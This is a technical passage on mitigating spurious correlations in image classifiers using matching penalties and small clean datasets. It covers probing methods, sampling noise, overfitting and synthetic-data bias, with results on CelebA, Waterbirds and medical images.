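1. Freeze the trained backbone and discard its head.
2. Train a new linear head on the biased set with ordinary training.
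3. Measure the new head's worst-group accuracy on held-out data.

The new head will use the cue if the cue is available from the backbone and helps on the biased set. Deng and colleagues ran this test on their CelebA backbones, using a ResNet-18. The table also includes a probe for sex and the effect of further training. Each entry shows the result without and with the penalty, averaged over three runs.

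| Method | Original head, worst group | Fresh head, worst group | Probe for sex, accuracy | After 30 more epochs, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.9 → 54.6 | 40.0 → 44.6 | 93.2 → 80.0 | 40.9 → 42.6 |
| LfF | 58.7 → 61.7 | 44.8 → 60.0 | 90.6 → 61.4 | 46.9 → 46.1 |
| JTT | 81.1 → 82.2 | 36.5 → 42.2 | 93.4 → 86.6 | 42.8 → 44.8 |
| DFR | 80.6 → 81.9 | 42.2 → 44.4 | 91.9 → 67.5 | 43.7 → 63.5 |
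| DebiAN | 64.4 → 65.4 | 45.4 → 52.6 | 92.8 → 65.2 | 43.7 → 45.7 |
| GroupDRO | 86.3 → 88.0 | 40.7 → 64.1 | 92.5 → 72.2 | 42.6 → 44.4 |

The GroupDRO results show why the test is useful. Worst-group accuracy was 86.3% with the original head but only 40.7% with a fresh one, about the same as a fresh head achieved on the backbone from ordinary training. Adding the penalty raised the original head's accuracy by only 1.7 points but raised the fresh head's to 64.1%, so the penalty changed the backbone in a way that the original head's accuracy barely showed.

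The benefit was much smaller for some other methods. With ordinary training, the fresh head improved from 40.0% to 44.6%, but the runs with the penalty had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, so the gain could be due to chance. GroupDRO with the penalty still lost 24 points when its head was replaced.

A low score could also mean that the backbone has lost the information needed for the task. To check this, Deng and colleagues trained other heads on validation images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy was then between 79.6% and 84.4% for every backbone, so all still contained useful information about hair colour. The two kinds of head were also fitted with different algorithms, so the gap between their scores does not exactly measure reliance on sex.

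### Probing for the cue within each class

A probe tests whether the cue can still be predicted from the frozen representation. For GroupDRO, the penalty lowered the sex probe's accuracy from 92.5% to 72.2%.

Women make up about 61% of CelebA's test images and are the majority among both blond and dark-haired people. A probe given only the hair class could therefore do no better than predict "woman" every time, for a baseline accuracy of about 61%. The actual probe reached 72.2%, so it must be using something else about the face. This means the penalty reduced the information about sex but did not remove it.

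A badly fitted probe can also produce a low score. With LfF and the penalty, the three runs averaged 61.4% with a standard deviation of 7.1, so at least one run scored lower than always giving the same answer would.

Deng and colleagues fitted one probe to all the images together. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, explain why such a pooled probe can miss a cue that is readable within each class. Let r be the representation, and let the cue c be 1 when present and 0 when absent. Let q be the share of examples in class 1. For classes 0 and 1, let m₀ and m₁ be the average representations, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ the shares of examples with the cue. Then

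Cov(r, c) = (1 − q)·Cov₀(r, c) + q·Cov₁(r, c) + q(1 − q)·(ρ₁ − ρ₀)·(m₁ − m₀)

where Cov₀ and Cov₁ are the covariances within each class. The last term is the part of the association that comes from the label. It is not zero if the cue goes with the label and the classes have different averages.

A pooled linear probe fails completely when the covariance on the left is zero. If the average representation still differs between the two classes, the first two terms must then cancel the last, so the representation and the cue still covary within at least one class. The cue can therefore remain readable within a class even when the pooled probe fails completely.

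He and colleagues demonstrated this with 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the cue was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. A tube was visible in 39% of the images with a collapsed lung and 1% of the others. They took representations from an existing network and used LEACE to equalise the overall average representations of images with and without a tube.

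The metric is AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen image with a tube a higher score than one without. Chance is 0.5. A pooled linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit the erasure, as the method guarantees. On new images, the best pooled probe reached 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. Among images with the same diagnosis, however, a probe reached 0.771, so the representation still contained information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, which the two pooled checks had missed.

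They then changed the erasure to equalise the averages within each diagnosis, which is the condition that a matching penalty aims for.

| AUROC on new images | No erasure | Overall averages equalised | Within-class averages equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, within each diagnosis, best probe | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

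Equalising the averages within each diagnosis preserved much more of the information needed for the task, but classifiers could still detect the tube. A small neural network could detect it from differences other than the average. Linear probes still worked on new patients, partly because only about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung were available to estimate the difference. When the researchers fitted the erasure on the same images they released, linear probes within each diagnosis fell to about chance.

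This experiment changed finished representations rather than training a backbone with a matching penalty, so its numbers may not apply to such training. The problem with pooled probes still applies, because the covariance formula holds for any representation.

The following procedure avoids it:

- **Fit and test a probe separately in each class.** Use examples with cue labels that played no part in training the backbone, and keep the probe's training and test examples separate.
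- **Report each class.** An average can hide one class in which the cue is easy to read.
- **Use a measure that allows for imbalance.** The AUROC works, as does accuracy averaged over examples with and without the cue.
- **Try a small neural network as well as a linear probe.** The linear result matters most for the existing head, while the nonlinear one shows what later layers or users could recover.
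- **Repeat the process with shuffled cue labels.** This shows what score can arise by chance. In the X-ray study, He and colleagues required a score above 0.578 before counting it as a sign of the cue.

Small clean sets limit the precision of this measurement. With 20 test examples that have the cue and 20 that lack it, the AUROC of a probe that can't detect the cue varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so a score of 0.6 could easily be due to chance.

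A positive result shows only that the information is available. Measuring worst-group accuracy can show whether the classifier uses it, as can changing the cue in the input and checking whether the prediction changes.

### Resuming ordinary training

People often keep training a model after its first release, for example when new data arrives. Deng and colleagues tested what happens when this later training omits the penalty. They trained all layers of each finished CelebA model for another 30 epochs on the original biased data, with no correction for bias.

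Most of the improvement disappeared. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.0% to 44.4% with the penalty and from 86.3% to 42.6% without it. For ordinary training, the penalty's advantage shrank from 10.7 points to 1.7.

The GroupDRO result also helps to interpret the frozen-backbone test. A fresh head on the frozen backbone kept 64.1% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 44.4% when the backbone was trained too, apparently because it relearned the cue. Anyone who fine-tunes such a model on biased data should keep using the penalty or another correction.

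DFR with the penalty was the exception, at 63.5% versus 43.7% without it. The standard deviation with the penalty was 12.7 points over three runs, so the average may depend on one or two unusually good runs. A fresh head on the same kind of backbone reached only 44.4%, which is another reason for caution.

### Effects on other attributes and tasks

Removing a cue can also remove information that resembles it. Deng and colleagues trained linear probes for attributes other than sex on the CelebA backbones. The table gives probe accuracy without and with the penalty on sex, and how strongly each attribute correlates with sex.

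| Attribute | Correlation with sex | Ordinary training | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing lipstick | 0.79 | 89.2 → 76.6 | 88.4 → 67.8 |
| Heavy makeup | 0.68 | 86.5 → 76.7 | 85.5 → 70.2 |
| Young | 0.44 | 83.9 → 81.2 | 83.7 → 80.1 |
| Attractive | 0.30 | 78.1 → 72.6 | 77.6 → 68.7 |
| Black hair | 0.11 | 85.5 → 82.8 | 85.9 → 82.5 |
| Mouth open | 0.10 | 74.7 → 75.4 | 74.2 → 73.9 |

Accuracy fell most for makeup and lipstick, as expected from their strong correlation with sex in these photographs. The penalty also reduced accuracy for some weakly correlated attributes, by 13.2 points for an open mouth with DebiAN and by 9.9 points for black hair with DFR.

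These losses don't necessarily affect the original task, but they matter when other tasks share the backbone, so any attribute those tasks depend on is worth probing for.

A transfer test gave mixed results. Deng and colleagues froze the backbones trained to recognise blond hair and fitted new heads to recognise smiling, using the standard biased data for that task. They again defined the groups by sex.

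| Method | Worst-group accuracy on smiling | Overall accuracy on smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.2 → 76.9 | 81.1 → 81.9 |
| LfF | 71.0 → 70.2 | 77.8 → 77.1 |
| JTT | 71.3 → 68.0 | 80.1 → 79.4 |
| DFR | 72.7 → 73.5 | 80.1 → 78.6 |
| DebiAN | 72.9 → 69.5 | 80.2 → 75.7 |
| GroupDRO | 74.0 → 79.6 | 80.4 → 82.4 |

GroupDRO improved most, as it did with a fresh head on the original task. Three of the six methods did worse on the worst group with the penalty, although the results for LfF and DebiAN varied widely between runs. A backbone that resists one cue on one task may therefore be better or worse for another, and finding out requires testing it on that task.

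### The missing test of Version A

The experiments in this section use either true cue labels or inferred groups across the training set, and none of them tests Version A with a small clean set. The cue-frequency identity makes it plausible that Version A would also work, but its weaker penalty, noisier averages and sensitivity to other differences between the two sets could reduce the gains by an amount these experiments don't measure.

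Waterbirds would be a convenient dataset for testing this, with an evenly split validation set of 1,199 images. A researcher could draw clean sets of, say, 5, 20 and 50 images per group from it, repeat each draw several times, and train without using cue labels for the biased set. They could choose λ on the remaining validation images and leave the official test set untouched until the end.

Two comparisons would be essential. One is ordinary training with the same clean images added to the classification loss, since any benefit might come only from having more unbiased examples. The other is Version B with all 4,795 background labels, which would show how much of its gain remains without those labels. Newly trained heads and within-class probes could then show whether the backbone had changed or only the final predictions.

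## When the clean set is tiny

When each class has only a few clean photographs, their average differs by chance from the average of all the clean photographs that could have been collected. This chance difference can be much larger than the difference the cue causes.

### The sampling error

Take one class. Let m be its true average representation in the biased data and m′ its true average in clean data. Training has only sample averages, m + e from n biased examples and m′ + e′ from n′ clean ones, where e and e′ are chance errors that average zero. The squared distance between the sample averages is

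‖m − m′‖² + ‖e‖² + ‖e′‖² + cross terms

In each cross term, a chance error multiplies either the fixed gap m − m′ or the other, independent error, so the cross terms average zero. The squared errors do not. If a feature has variance σ², its average over n examples has variance σ²/n. Adding up the features gives the same formula as for small batches:

expected squared distance = ‖m − m′‖² + S/n + S′/n′

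where S and S′ are now the spreads of the class in the two sets. The formula holds whether or not the features are correlated.

Suppose the representation has 512 features, as in a ResNet-18, each with a variance of 1. The clean set has 8 examples per class, the biased set is so large that S/n is negligible, and the true gap has length 3. The noise term is then 512/8 = 64, and the true squared distance is 9. The measured squared distance therefore averages 73, and the cue accounts for only 12% of it. Reducing the noise to 9 takes about 57 clean examples per class, and reducing it to 0.9, a tenth of the true squared distance, takes about 570. Running averages over batches do not help, because every batch draws on the same eight clean examples per class.

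Cue labels help when they cover the whole training set, but barely help when they cover only the clean set. By the cue-frequency identity, if the biased and clean averages differ by 3, the averages of the two groups of waterbirds are 3/0.45 ≈ 6.7 apart. The table compares the options for waterbirds.

| Comparison | Examples behind the averages | True squared distance | Expected noise |
|---|---|---|---|
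| Version A with a small clean set | very many and 8 | 9 | 64 |
| Version B within the same clean set | 4 and 4 | 44 | 256 |
| Version B on the Waterbirds training set | about 1,060 and 56 | 44 | 9.6 |

The published tests of Version B used averages of the last kind or better, so they say little about a clean set of eight.

### Two effects on training

As with small batches, if the gradient passes through both averages, training can reduce the noise term by compressing each class. Shrinking every example's deviation from its class average by 10% lowers the noise from 64 to 52, a reduction of 12, compared with only 9 from removing the cue entirely. Compression may erase harmless variation, such as differences between species that help to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation within the class stops compression from lowering the noise, because the scaled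 variance is always 1.

The penalty also pulls the model towards the quirks of the particular clean examples. In the worked example, the chance error in the clean average has a length of about 8, compared with 3 for the cue. If six of the eight waterbirds happen to face left, the penalty acts on features that encode direction. If most are gulls, it acts on features that distinguish gulls from ducks. Treating the clean average as a constant does not prevent this, because the constant includes the error.

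*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) makes the same criticism of methods that give small groups more weight, namely that a few examples do not cover the variation within a group. It adds that the problem is worse when there are several cues. With two binary cues, a balanced set of eight images has only two for each combination.

### Memorising the clean set

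If the gradient passes through the clean average, a large network can also lower the penalty by memorising the clean photographs while still relying on the spurious cue.

In *FRAPPÉ*, Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023) observed a failure of this kind on Adult, a data set of about 49,000 people. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and gender is the cue. They used MinDiff, which penalizes the MMD between the network's outputs for two groups of the same class. The classification loss used every training example, but only 0.1% of them, a few dozen people, had the gender labels needed to compute the penalty.

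During training, the difference in false positive rates between men and women soon vanished on the labelled people but kept growing on test data. When everyone had a gender label, the difference was low on both the training and test data. With 0.1% of the labels, MinDiff did no better than a crude baseline that replaces a random share of an ordinary model's predictions with the favourable outcome. Ţifrea and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment with labels on 10% of the data, which did not show this failure. Their labelled people came from the biased data, so they were testing Version B with few cue labels, not a balanced clean set.

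Networks can pick up a chance pattern from very few images. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added an artificial pattern to a few images of one class in training sets of 50,000 or 60,000 images. Three images with the strongest random pattern were enough for the networks to associate that pattern with the class on new images, in all six combinations of data set and class shown. A watermark on two or three photographs in the clean set could have a similar effect if those photographs are included in the classification loss.

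A related failure can occur even when the whole training set has cue labels. In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) applied MinDiff to Waterbirds and CelebA with every cue label available, and varied the size of the network. The table shows the CelebA networks' miss rate for blond men minus their miss rate for blond women, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

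| Network width | Large enough to fit the training data | No penalty | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | 48.8 | 37.1 |
| 9 | no | 44.8 | 42.4 |
| 19 | yes | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| 64 | yes | 42.5 | 41.6 |

As with matched average predictions, the penalty fades once the network fits its training data. The training gap is then zero, but the gap on new images is still over 40 points. A penalty on representations doesn't necessarily fade, because a head can classify two groups perfectly even when their average representations are far apart.

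### When a perfect fit rules out invariance

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some problems no classifier learned by fitting the training data perfectly can be free of the cue. In their model, an input of class y = ±1 has the average

y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s

plus independent Gaussian noise in each of d features. The vector μ_c is the shift due to the class, and μ_s is a perpendicular shift due to the cue. The number θ, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly the cue goes with the label. There are two training sets that differ only in θ and in size. The first has θ = 1, like an extreme biased set, and a clean set would have θ = 0.

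The theorem concerns linear classifiers and makes these assumptions:

- Each set has more than 65 examples.
- There are more features than examples.
- The directions of μ_c and μ_s are random, and the learning method does not know them.
- The classifier puts every training example on the correct side of its boundary with some margin, which can be arbitrarily small.
- The cue is not too strongly reversed in the second set. A clean set always meets this condition.

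For any such sample sizes and margin, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of features for which three statements hold, each with probability at least 99%. A two-stage method finds a classifier whose error stays below any chosen target for every θ. Averaging the training examples, each multiplied by the sign of its label, gives a classifier that fits the training data perfectly. But every classifier learned from the data that fits them with the required margin has an error of at least 50% for some θ.

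The reason is easiest to see when the second set is clean. When d is very large, predictions depend almost entirely on the part of the weight vector that is a weighted sum of training examples. The noise in different examples is also nearly perpendicular, so fitting a biased example requires putting weight on it, which adds μ_s to the weight vector. With 800 biased and 100 clean examples of equal weight, the classifier contains 900 parts of μ_c and 800 parts of μ_s. If the cue's squared strength is more than 9/8 of the class's, the cue contributes more to the score than the class does, and reversing the cue pushes the error above 50%.

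The classifier μ_c ignores the cue and fits all the data, but the theorem shows that no method can reliably pick out such a classifier from the others.

In simulations with these sample sizes, θ = 1 and θ = 0, Wald and colleagues tested several penalties, including the MMD and CORAL, which compares covariances. With few features, the penalties clearly improved accuracy at the worst θ. As the number of features grew, every method except the two-stage one fitted the training data perfectly, and the penalties' advantage over ordinary training shrank towards zero. On Waterbirds, they trained a linear classifier on random features computed from a fixed network, with MinDiff as the penalty. The penalty reduced the gap in miss rates only up to about 1,000 features, when the classifier began to fit the data perfectly.

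These results show that adding a penalty to a large network doesn't guarantee success, but they don't prove that a matching penalty on a trained backbone must fail. The theorem covers linear classifiers on fixed features and requires a perfect fit to both sets, while Version A can leave the clean images out of the classification loss.

### Checking with held-out clean examples

If the model memorises the clean examples used in the penalty, their class average will differ from that of clean examples kept out of it. One can test for this by comparing the biased class average with the average of the held-out clean images, preferably using biased images that are also outside the training set.

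The raw distance is misleading here because, in the worked example with eight held-out images per class, the squared distance is about 64 even if the backbone ignores the cue. Subtracting S′/n′, with S′ estimated from the same images, removes this noise on average. If the corrected distance stays well above zero while the training penalty is close to zero, the network has probably overfitted the clean examples.

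The estimate from eight images is still rough. If the features are independent and Gaussian, the corrected value has a standard deviation of about 4.8 when the true value is 9, so one class alone cannot reliably tell us whether a cue remains. Repeating the training with different clean examples in the penalty also helps, because large swings in held-out accuracy suggest that the results depend on which examples were used.

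A shortage of clean examples also makes it harder to choose settings. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five correction methods, none of them a matching penalty, on small image sets whose validation data shared the strong bias. They found that the validation data had too few minority examples to choose a model and settings reliably.

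### What a handful of labels achieved in domain adaptation

Results from few-label domain adaptation are more encouraging. Motiian and colleagues tested their contrastive loss, CCSA, on two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS. They trained on one collection plus a few labelled images per digit from the second, then measured accuracy on the second. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten runs.

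| Labelled target images per class | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 65.4% | 85.0% | 90.1% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| USPS to MNIST | 58.6% | 78.4% | 85.8% | 88.8% | 90.0% |

One image per class brought most of the gain. In transfer from MNIST to USPS, pulling same-class examples together also beat fine-tuning on the target images. Adding the term that pushes different classes apart improved the results further.

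With squared distances, the average pull on a biased example over its same-class pairs is exactly towards the average of the clean examples. That average has the same chance error as before, so avoiding sampling error does not explain the success. A more likely explanation is that the two digit collections differ in style across nearly every image, so a single example reveals a lot about the difference. But in a clean set for Waterbirds, each photograph looks like an ordinary training image, and only the mix of backgrounds differs.

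Hedegaard and colleagues later repeated such experiments under their corrected protocol. On Office-31, which contains photographs of 31 kinds of office object from three sources, CCSA's average accuracy with three target images per class fell only from 83.1% to 82.2%. Another method, d-SNE, fell from 83.6% to 81.6%. In transfer from MNIST to USPS with one target image per digit, CCSA rose from 85.0% to 89.1% and d-SNE fell from 92.9% to 88.3%. A few labels still helped under the corrected protocol, but the two methods were now within one percentage point of each other on both tasks.

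Even the corrected protocol relied on labels beyond those in the training set. On Office-31, it used all target images outside the training and test sets for validation. For the webcam photographs, that was about 460 labelled images, compared with 93 for training. Someone with only eight clean images per class doesn't have that many extra labelled images for validation.

### Getting more from few examples

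Subtracting the expected noise corrects the reported penalty, which makes runs easier to compare, but it does little for training. If the clean average is a constant and the features are scaled, the subtracted amount is also constant, so the gradient doesn't change. If the gradient passes through both averages, the correction removes the reward for compressing the classes, but the model is still pulled towards the quirks of the clean set.

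Shrinkage moves the clean average part of the way towards the biased one, on the assumption that much of the measured gap is noise. The best factor in the worked example keeps 9/73, or 12%, of the gap, which reduces the expected squared error of the estimated gap from 64 to 7.9. But assuming no gap gives an error of 9, so the eight clean examples add almost nothing if all features shrink equally. With a constant clean average, shrinking all features equally has the same effect on the gradient as multiplying λ by 0.12.

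Shrinking features selectively can do much better when the cue is concentrated in a few features. Each feature's gap has a standard error of 0.35, so a rule could keep only gaps larger than three standard errors, about 1.06. If one feature carries the whole cue, its gap of 3 easily passes, and only one or two of the others pass by chance. But if the cue is spread evenly over all 512 features, each true gap is 0.13, and the rule discards nearly all of the cue.

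Matching in fewer dimensions reduces the noise. If ten directions contain the whole gap, the noise falls from 64 to 10/8 = 1.25. The directions should come from other data, such as the main directions of variation within each class of the biased set, because directions chosen to fit the clean examples would reflect the peculiarities of those few examples. However, the penalty then ignores any part of the cue outside the chosen directions.

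Pooling the gaps across classes helps if the cue shifts every class in the same way, but the gaps must be combined with the right signs. Waterbirds have more water behind them in the biased set than in the clean set, and landbirds have less, so their gaps point in opposite directions and averaging them cancels the cue. Taking half the difference between the two gaps keeps the true length of 3 and halves the noise to 32. With more classes, the right signs and weights depend on how often the cue occurs in each class, so choosing them may require cue labels. Pooling also misses any effect the cue has on one class alone.

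### Restraining the network

A lower penalty weight limits the damage from a noisy clean average but leaves more of the cue in the representation. Work on invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which seeks a representation on which the same classifier is best in every training set, supports a moderate weight. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) notes that with finite samples there may be no predictor that meets this condition exactly. A fixed penalty weight could tolerate the sampling noise, while a weight that grows without limit probably would not. However, a fixed weight does not fully solve the problem. According to *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), the usual penalty form of IRM still overfits when the training sets have little variety.

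Veldanda and colleagues compared early stopping with weight decay and with flooding, which reverses the gradient whenever the classification loss falls below a set level. The table shows results for their largest CelebA network. The error rates were measured after choosing a separate decision threshold for each sex so that the miss rates differ by at most ten points.

| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
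| No penalty | 5.8% |
| Penalty, λ = 1.5 | 6.1% |
| With weight decay of 0.001 | 5.1% |
| With weight decay of 0.1 | 6.6% |
| With early stopping | 4.7% |
| With flooding at a loss of 0.1 | 4.7% |

The comparison does not include early stopping without the penalty, so some of the gain may come from early stopping alone. On Waterbirds, early stopping and weight decay helped considerably, but flooding helped only a little. On CelebA, stopping according to the classification loss on validation data gave the 4.7% in the table, while adding the penalty to that loss gave 6.8%. Ţifrea and colleagues point out that stopping early enough to keep the penalty effective can leave the classifier undertrained.

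Yang and colleagues found that weight decay and adding random noise to the inputs weakened the patterns their networks had learned from a few images, but clipping large gradients did not.

Another approach is to train only a small part of the model with the penalty. Ţifrea and colleagues first train an ordinary network and freeze it. They then train a small correction to its scores, using the penalty on the labelled examples and a second term that keeps the new predictions close to the old ones on all the data. With gender labels on 0.1% of Adult, this method produced gaps about as low as MinDiff's with far fewer errors, even without early stopping.

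Wald and colleagues use a similar two-stage method. They train one classifier on each data set, then use held-out examples to choose how to combine the two, requiring one class to have the same average score in both sets. This applies Version A's comparison to scores, and the second stage fits only two numbers. On Waterbirds, where they trained one classifier per background and reused the training images for the second stage, the penalty enforcing this condition reduced the gap in miss rates by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. But if the second set is perfectly clean, the condition pushes the weight on the biased classifier towards zero as the samples grow, leaving only the classifier trained on the clean set.

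Both methods leave the original representation unchanged, so the cue stays in the backbone.

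## When the clean set is unrepresentative

Collecting more clean photographs reduces the random error in their average, but it does not remove the error caused by systematic differences between the photographs and the data they should represent.

### A clean set that keeps some of the bias

In the two-number model, b measures how strongly the representation encodes the background, and a balanced clean set gives a penalty of 0.81b². If the background instead agrees with the label in 80% of the clean examples, waterbirds average 0.9b in the biased set and 0.6b in the clean set, so the penalty is only 0.09b², one-ninth as large. If the gradient passes through both averages, λ has to be nine times as large to compensate. If the clean average is treated as a constant, the slope falls from 1.62b to 0.54b, so tripling λ is enough. In both cases, the larger λ also increases the penalty on every other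 difference between the sets.

The cue-frequency identity implies that a cue produces no gap if, within each class, it is equally common in the biased data and the clean set. For example, a photographer's watermark might appear on 60% of the waterbirds and 5% of the landbirds in both sets. Version A cannot detect such a cue, and Version B can detect it only if someone has labelled it.

A typical sign of an unrepresentative clean set is a penalty that starts close to zero in a network known to depend on the cue. Accuracy on the clean set is misleading because a classifier that uses only the background would score 80% on it. The remedy is to label the background in each clean photograph, which takes little work for a small set, and weight the photographs so that both backgrounds count equally. If 16 of 20 waterbirds have water behind them, those 16 get a weight of 0.625 and the other four get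 2.5. The weighted average is about as noisy as an unweighted average of 13 photographs.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, in both the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Retraining only the head clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They did not test a matching penalty, but the cue-frequency identity predicts the same pattern for Version A.

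Images generated to provide balanced data can themselves be biased. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, report that the image generator Stable Diffusion often drew water when prompted for a waterbird on land. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, measured the effect of such imbalance by training networks to recognise smiles, first on synthetic faces and then on real ones, with sex as the spurious cue.

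| Synthetic faces | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.9% |
| Same bias as the real training set | 69.6% |
| Prompts that did not mention sex | 77.6% |
| Equal numbers in every group | 82.3% |

A biased clean set is also unreliable for choosing settings. When Delzer and Bender tuned ordinary classifiers on validation data that shared the training bias, worst-group accuracy on new images was below 10% in several cases.

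### Differences unrelated to the cue

The biased data and the clean set may come from different cameras, hospitals, writers or years. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) lists scanners, scanning protocols and hospital tags among the common sources of misleading cues in medical images. A clean set from another hospital could differ from the biased data in all three.

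The penalty applies to any difference in class averages between the two datasets, whatever its cause. If the clean photographs are blurrier, features that respond to fine feather texture will have lower averages in the clean set. The penalty then suppresses those features, even if they help to tell waterbirds from landbirds.

The direction of the gaps can help separate the camera's effect from the background's. Suppose one number in the representation stores the background with strength b, and the clean set's camera adds d to it. The biased average minus the clean average is then 0.9b − d for waterbirds and −0.9b − d for landbirds. The background shifts the two gaps in opposite directions, while the camera shifts both in the same direction. Half the difference between the gaps is 0.9b, so a penalty on that quantity does not depend on the camera, provided the camera affects both classes equally.

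Comparing the same group in both sets gives a more direct test. Waterbirds on water should have the same average in the biased set as in the clean set, apart from sampling error. If they do not, the two sets differ in something other than the background.

The size of that gap can also be used as a correction. *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (2025) estimates how synthetic examples differ from real ones in the majority class, where real examples are plentiful, and uses that estimate to correct the minority class. The remaining error depends on how much this difference varies between the two classes. With a clean set, one could measure the shift for waterbirds on water and subtract it from the average for all clean waterbirds, assuming that the camera affects waterbirds on land in the same way.

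### Real and synthetic images

Synthetic images can balance the cue perfectly and still introduce a new one, because generators leave traces that a network can detect. Suppose someone adds synthetic images to Waterbirds until every group has 3,500 images. With rounded counts, the result is:

| Group | Real | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 1,060 | 2,440 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 3,444 |
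| Landbirds on water | 180 | 3,320 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,500 | 0 |

Over the whole set, a land background does not predict the type of bird. But every synthetic image with a land background shows a waterbird, while 98% of the real ones show a landbird. A network that can tell synthetic images from real ones can therefore still use the background to predict the bird.

Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding synthetic images cannot remove this problem when the cue favours different classes in the real data. The label can be independent of the cue and the image's source together only if it is independent of the cue among the real images alone. Adding synthetic images doesn't change the real ones, so the label and the cue remain correlated there.

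To solve this, they train the network in two stages, first on a synthetic set with equal numbers of images in every group and then on the biased real data. Neither stage mixes synthetic and real images, so recognising an image's source never helps the network predict its label.

The experiment used SpuCo Animals, which has two classes of bird and two of dog, with backgrounds as the spurious features. The table shows accuracy on real images, averaged over several strengths of bias. Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy over all groups.

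| Training data | Worst group | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Synthetic only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Real plus a balanced synthetic set, mixed | 48.9% | 76.8% |
| Real plus synthetic images to even out the groups, mixed | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Real, then synthetic | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Synthetic, then real | 72.6% | 83.4% |

Changing the order of the stages changed worst-group accuracy by 13 points but balanced accuracy by less than one point. In a plot of the representations, real and synthetic images formed separate clusters after mixed training but were much closer together after two-stage training.

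A later experiment on chest CT scans found a similar advantage. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 on 40,000 balanced synthetic images, either mixing in 500 real images or adding a second stage with 585 real images. In the worst-performing of ten groups defined by age and sex, the Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect predictions, about 0 for guessing) was 0.157 with mixed training and 0.524 with two stages. The second stage also used a learning rate ten times lower, so separating the data may not explain the whole difference.

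The second stage can bring the bias back because it uses the biased data. Basu and colleagues therefore freeze the backbone after the synthetic stage and train only the head on real images. They also use a different classification loss. With images from unmodified Stable Diffusion, these two changes raised worst-group accuracy from 69.5% to 74.6% on Waterbirds and from 68.9% to 76.4% on CelebA, but lowered it from 67.4% to 62.0% on UTKFace, a set of face photographs.

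These experiments trained on far more synthetic images than a small clean set would contain, and none used a matching penalty. Their solution does not carry over directly to Version A, which has to compare the biased set with the clean set at every step. If the clean set is synthetic, the penalty also acts on the generator's artifacts and on any detail it draws badly.

Version B avoids this if both averages come from synthetic images, for example synthetic waterbirds on water and synthetic waterbirds on land. Traces that affect both groups equally then cancel out. The cue labels come from the prompts, but someone should check them against the images, since generators do not always follow prompts.

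### A different mix of subtypes

Suppose 70% of the waterbirds in the biased set are ducks and 30% are gulls, but every waterbird in the clean set is a gull. Let the backbone store the species as +e for a duck and −e for a gull, in a separate number from the background. The species number averages 0.7e − 0.3e = 0.4e in the biased set and −e in the clean set. The squared distance for waterbirds is therefore

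0.81b² + 1.96e²

If the backbone encodes species and background equally strongly, species accounts for 71% of the penalty. More gull photographs would not change this. A drop in held-out accuracy for ducks on both backgrounds is one sign of the problem.

If the species are known, the simplest remedy is to compare the clean gulls only with gulls from the biased data. This removes the species term and leaves 0.81b². But the penalty then no longer covers ducks, so it may miss a background feature that the backbone uses only for ducks.

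If the clean set has some ducks, reweighting can use all the photographs. Suppose it has 4 ducks and 16 gulls. Weighting each duck by 3.5 and each gull by 0.375 reproduces the biased set's 70:30 mix, but makes the clean average as noisy as an average of about eight photographs. Reweighting the biased set to match the clean mix is better because the biased set has many more examples. Each biased duck gets a weight of 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29 and each biased gull 0.8/0.3 ≈ 2.67, and the clean average keeps the precision of 20 photographs.

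Reweighting can also unbalance the spurious cue. Suppose 10 of the 20 clean waterbirds are on water, including all four ducks. Reweighting these waterbirds to 70% ducks raises the share on water from 50% to 81%, which brings back the residual bias described earlier. The backgrounds should therefore be balanced within each species as well as within each class.

Matching each species separately prevents such shifts if each species appears on both backgrounds, but each average then uses fewer clean examples. With four ducks, the duck average has five times the sampling variance of an average over 20 birds. If the subtypes aren't recorded, clustering the representations may reveal them, or a method such as Hu and Chen's can infer them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tests methods for finding unlabelled groups on data that include handwritten digits, where the hidden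 group is the digit.

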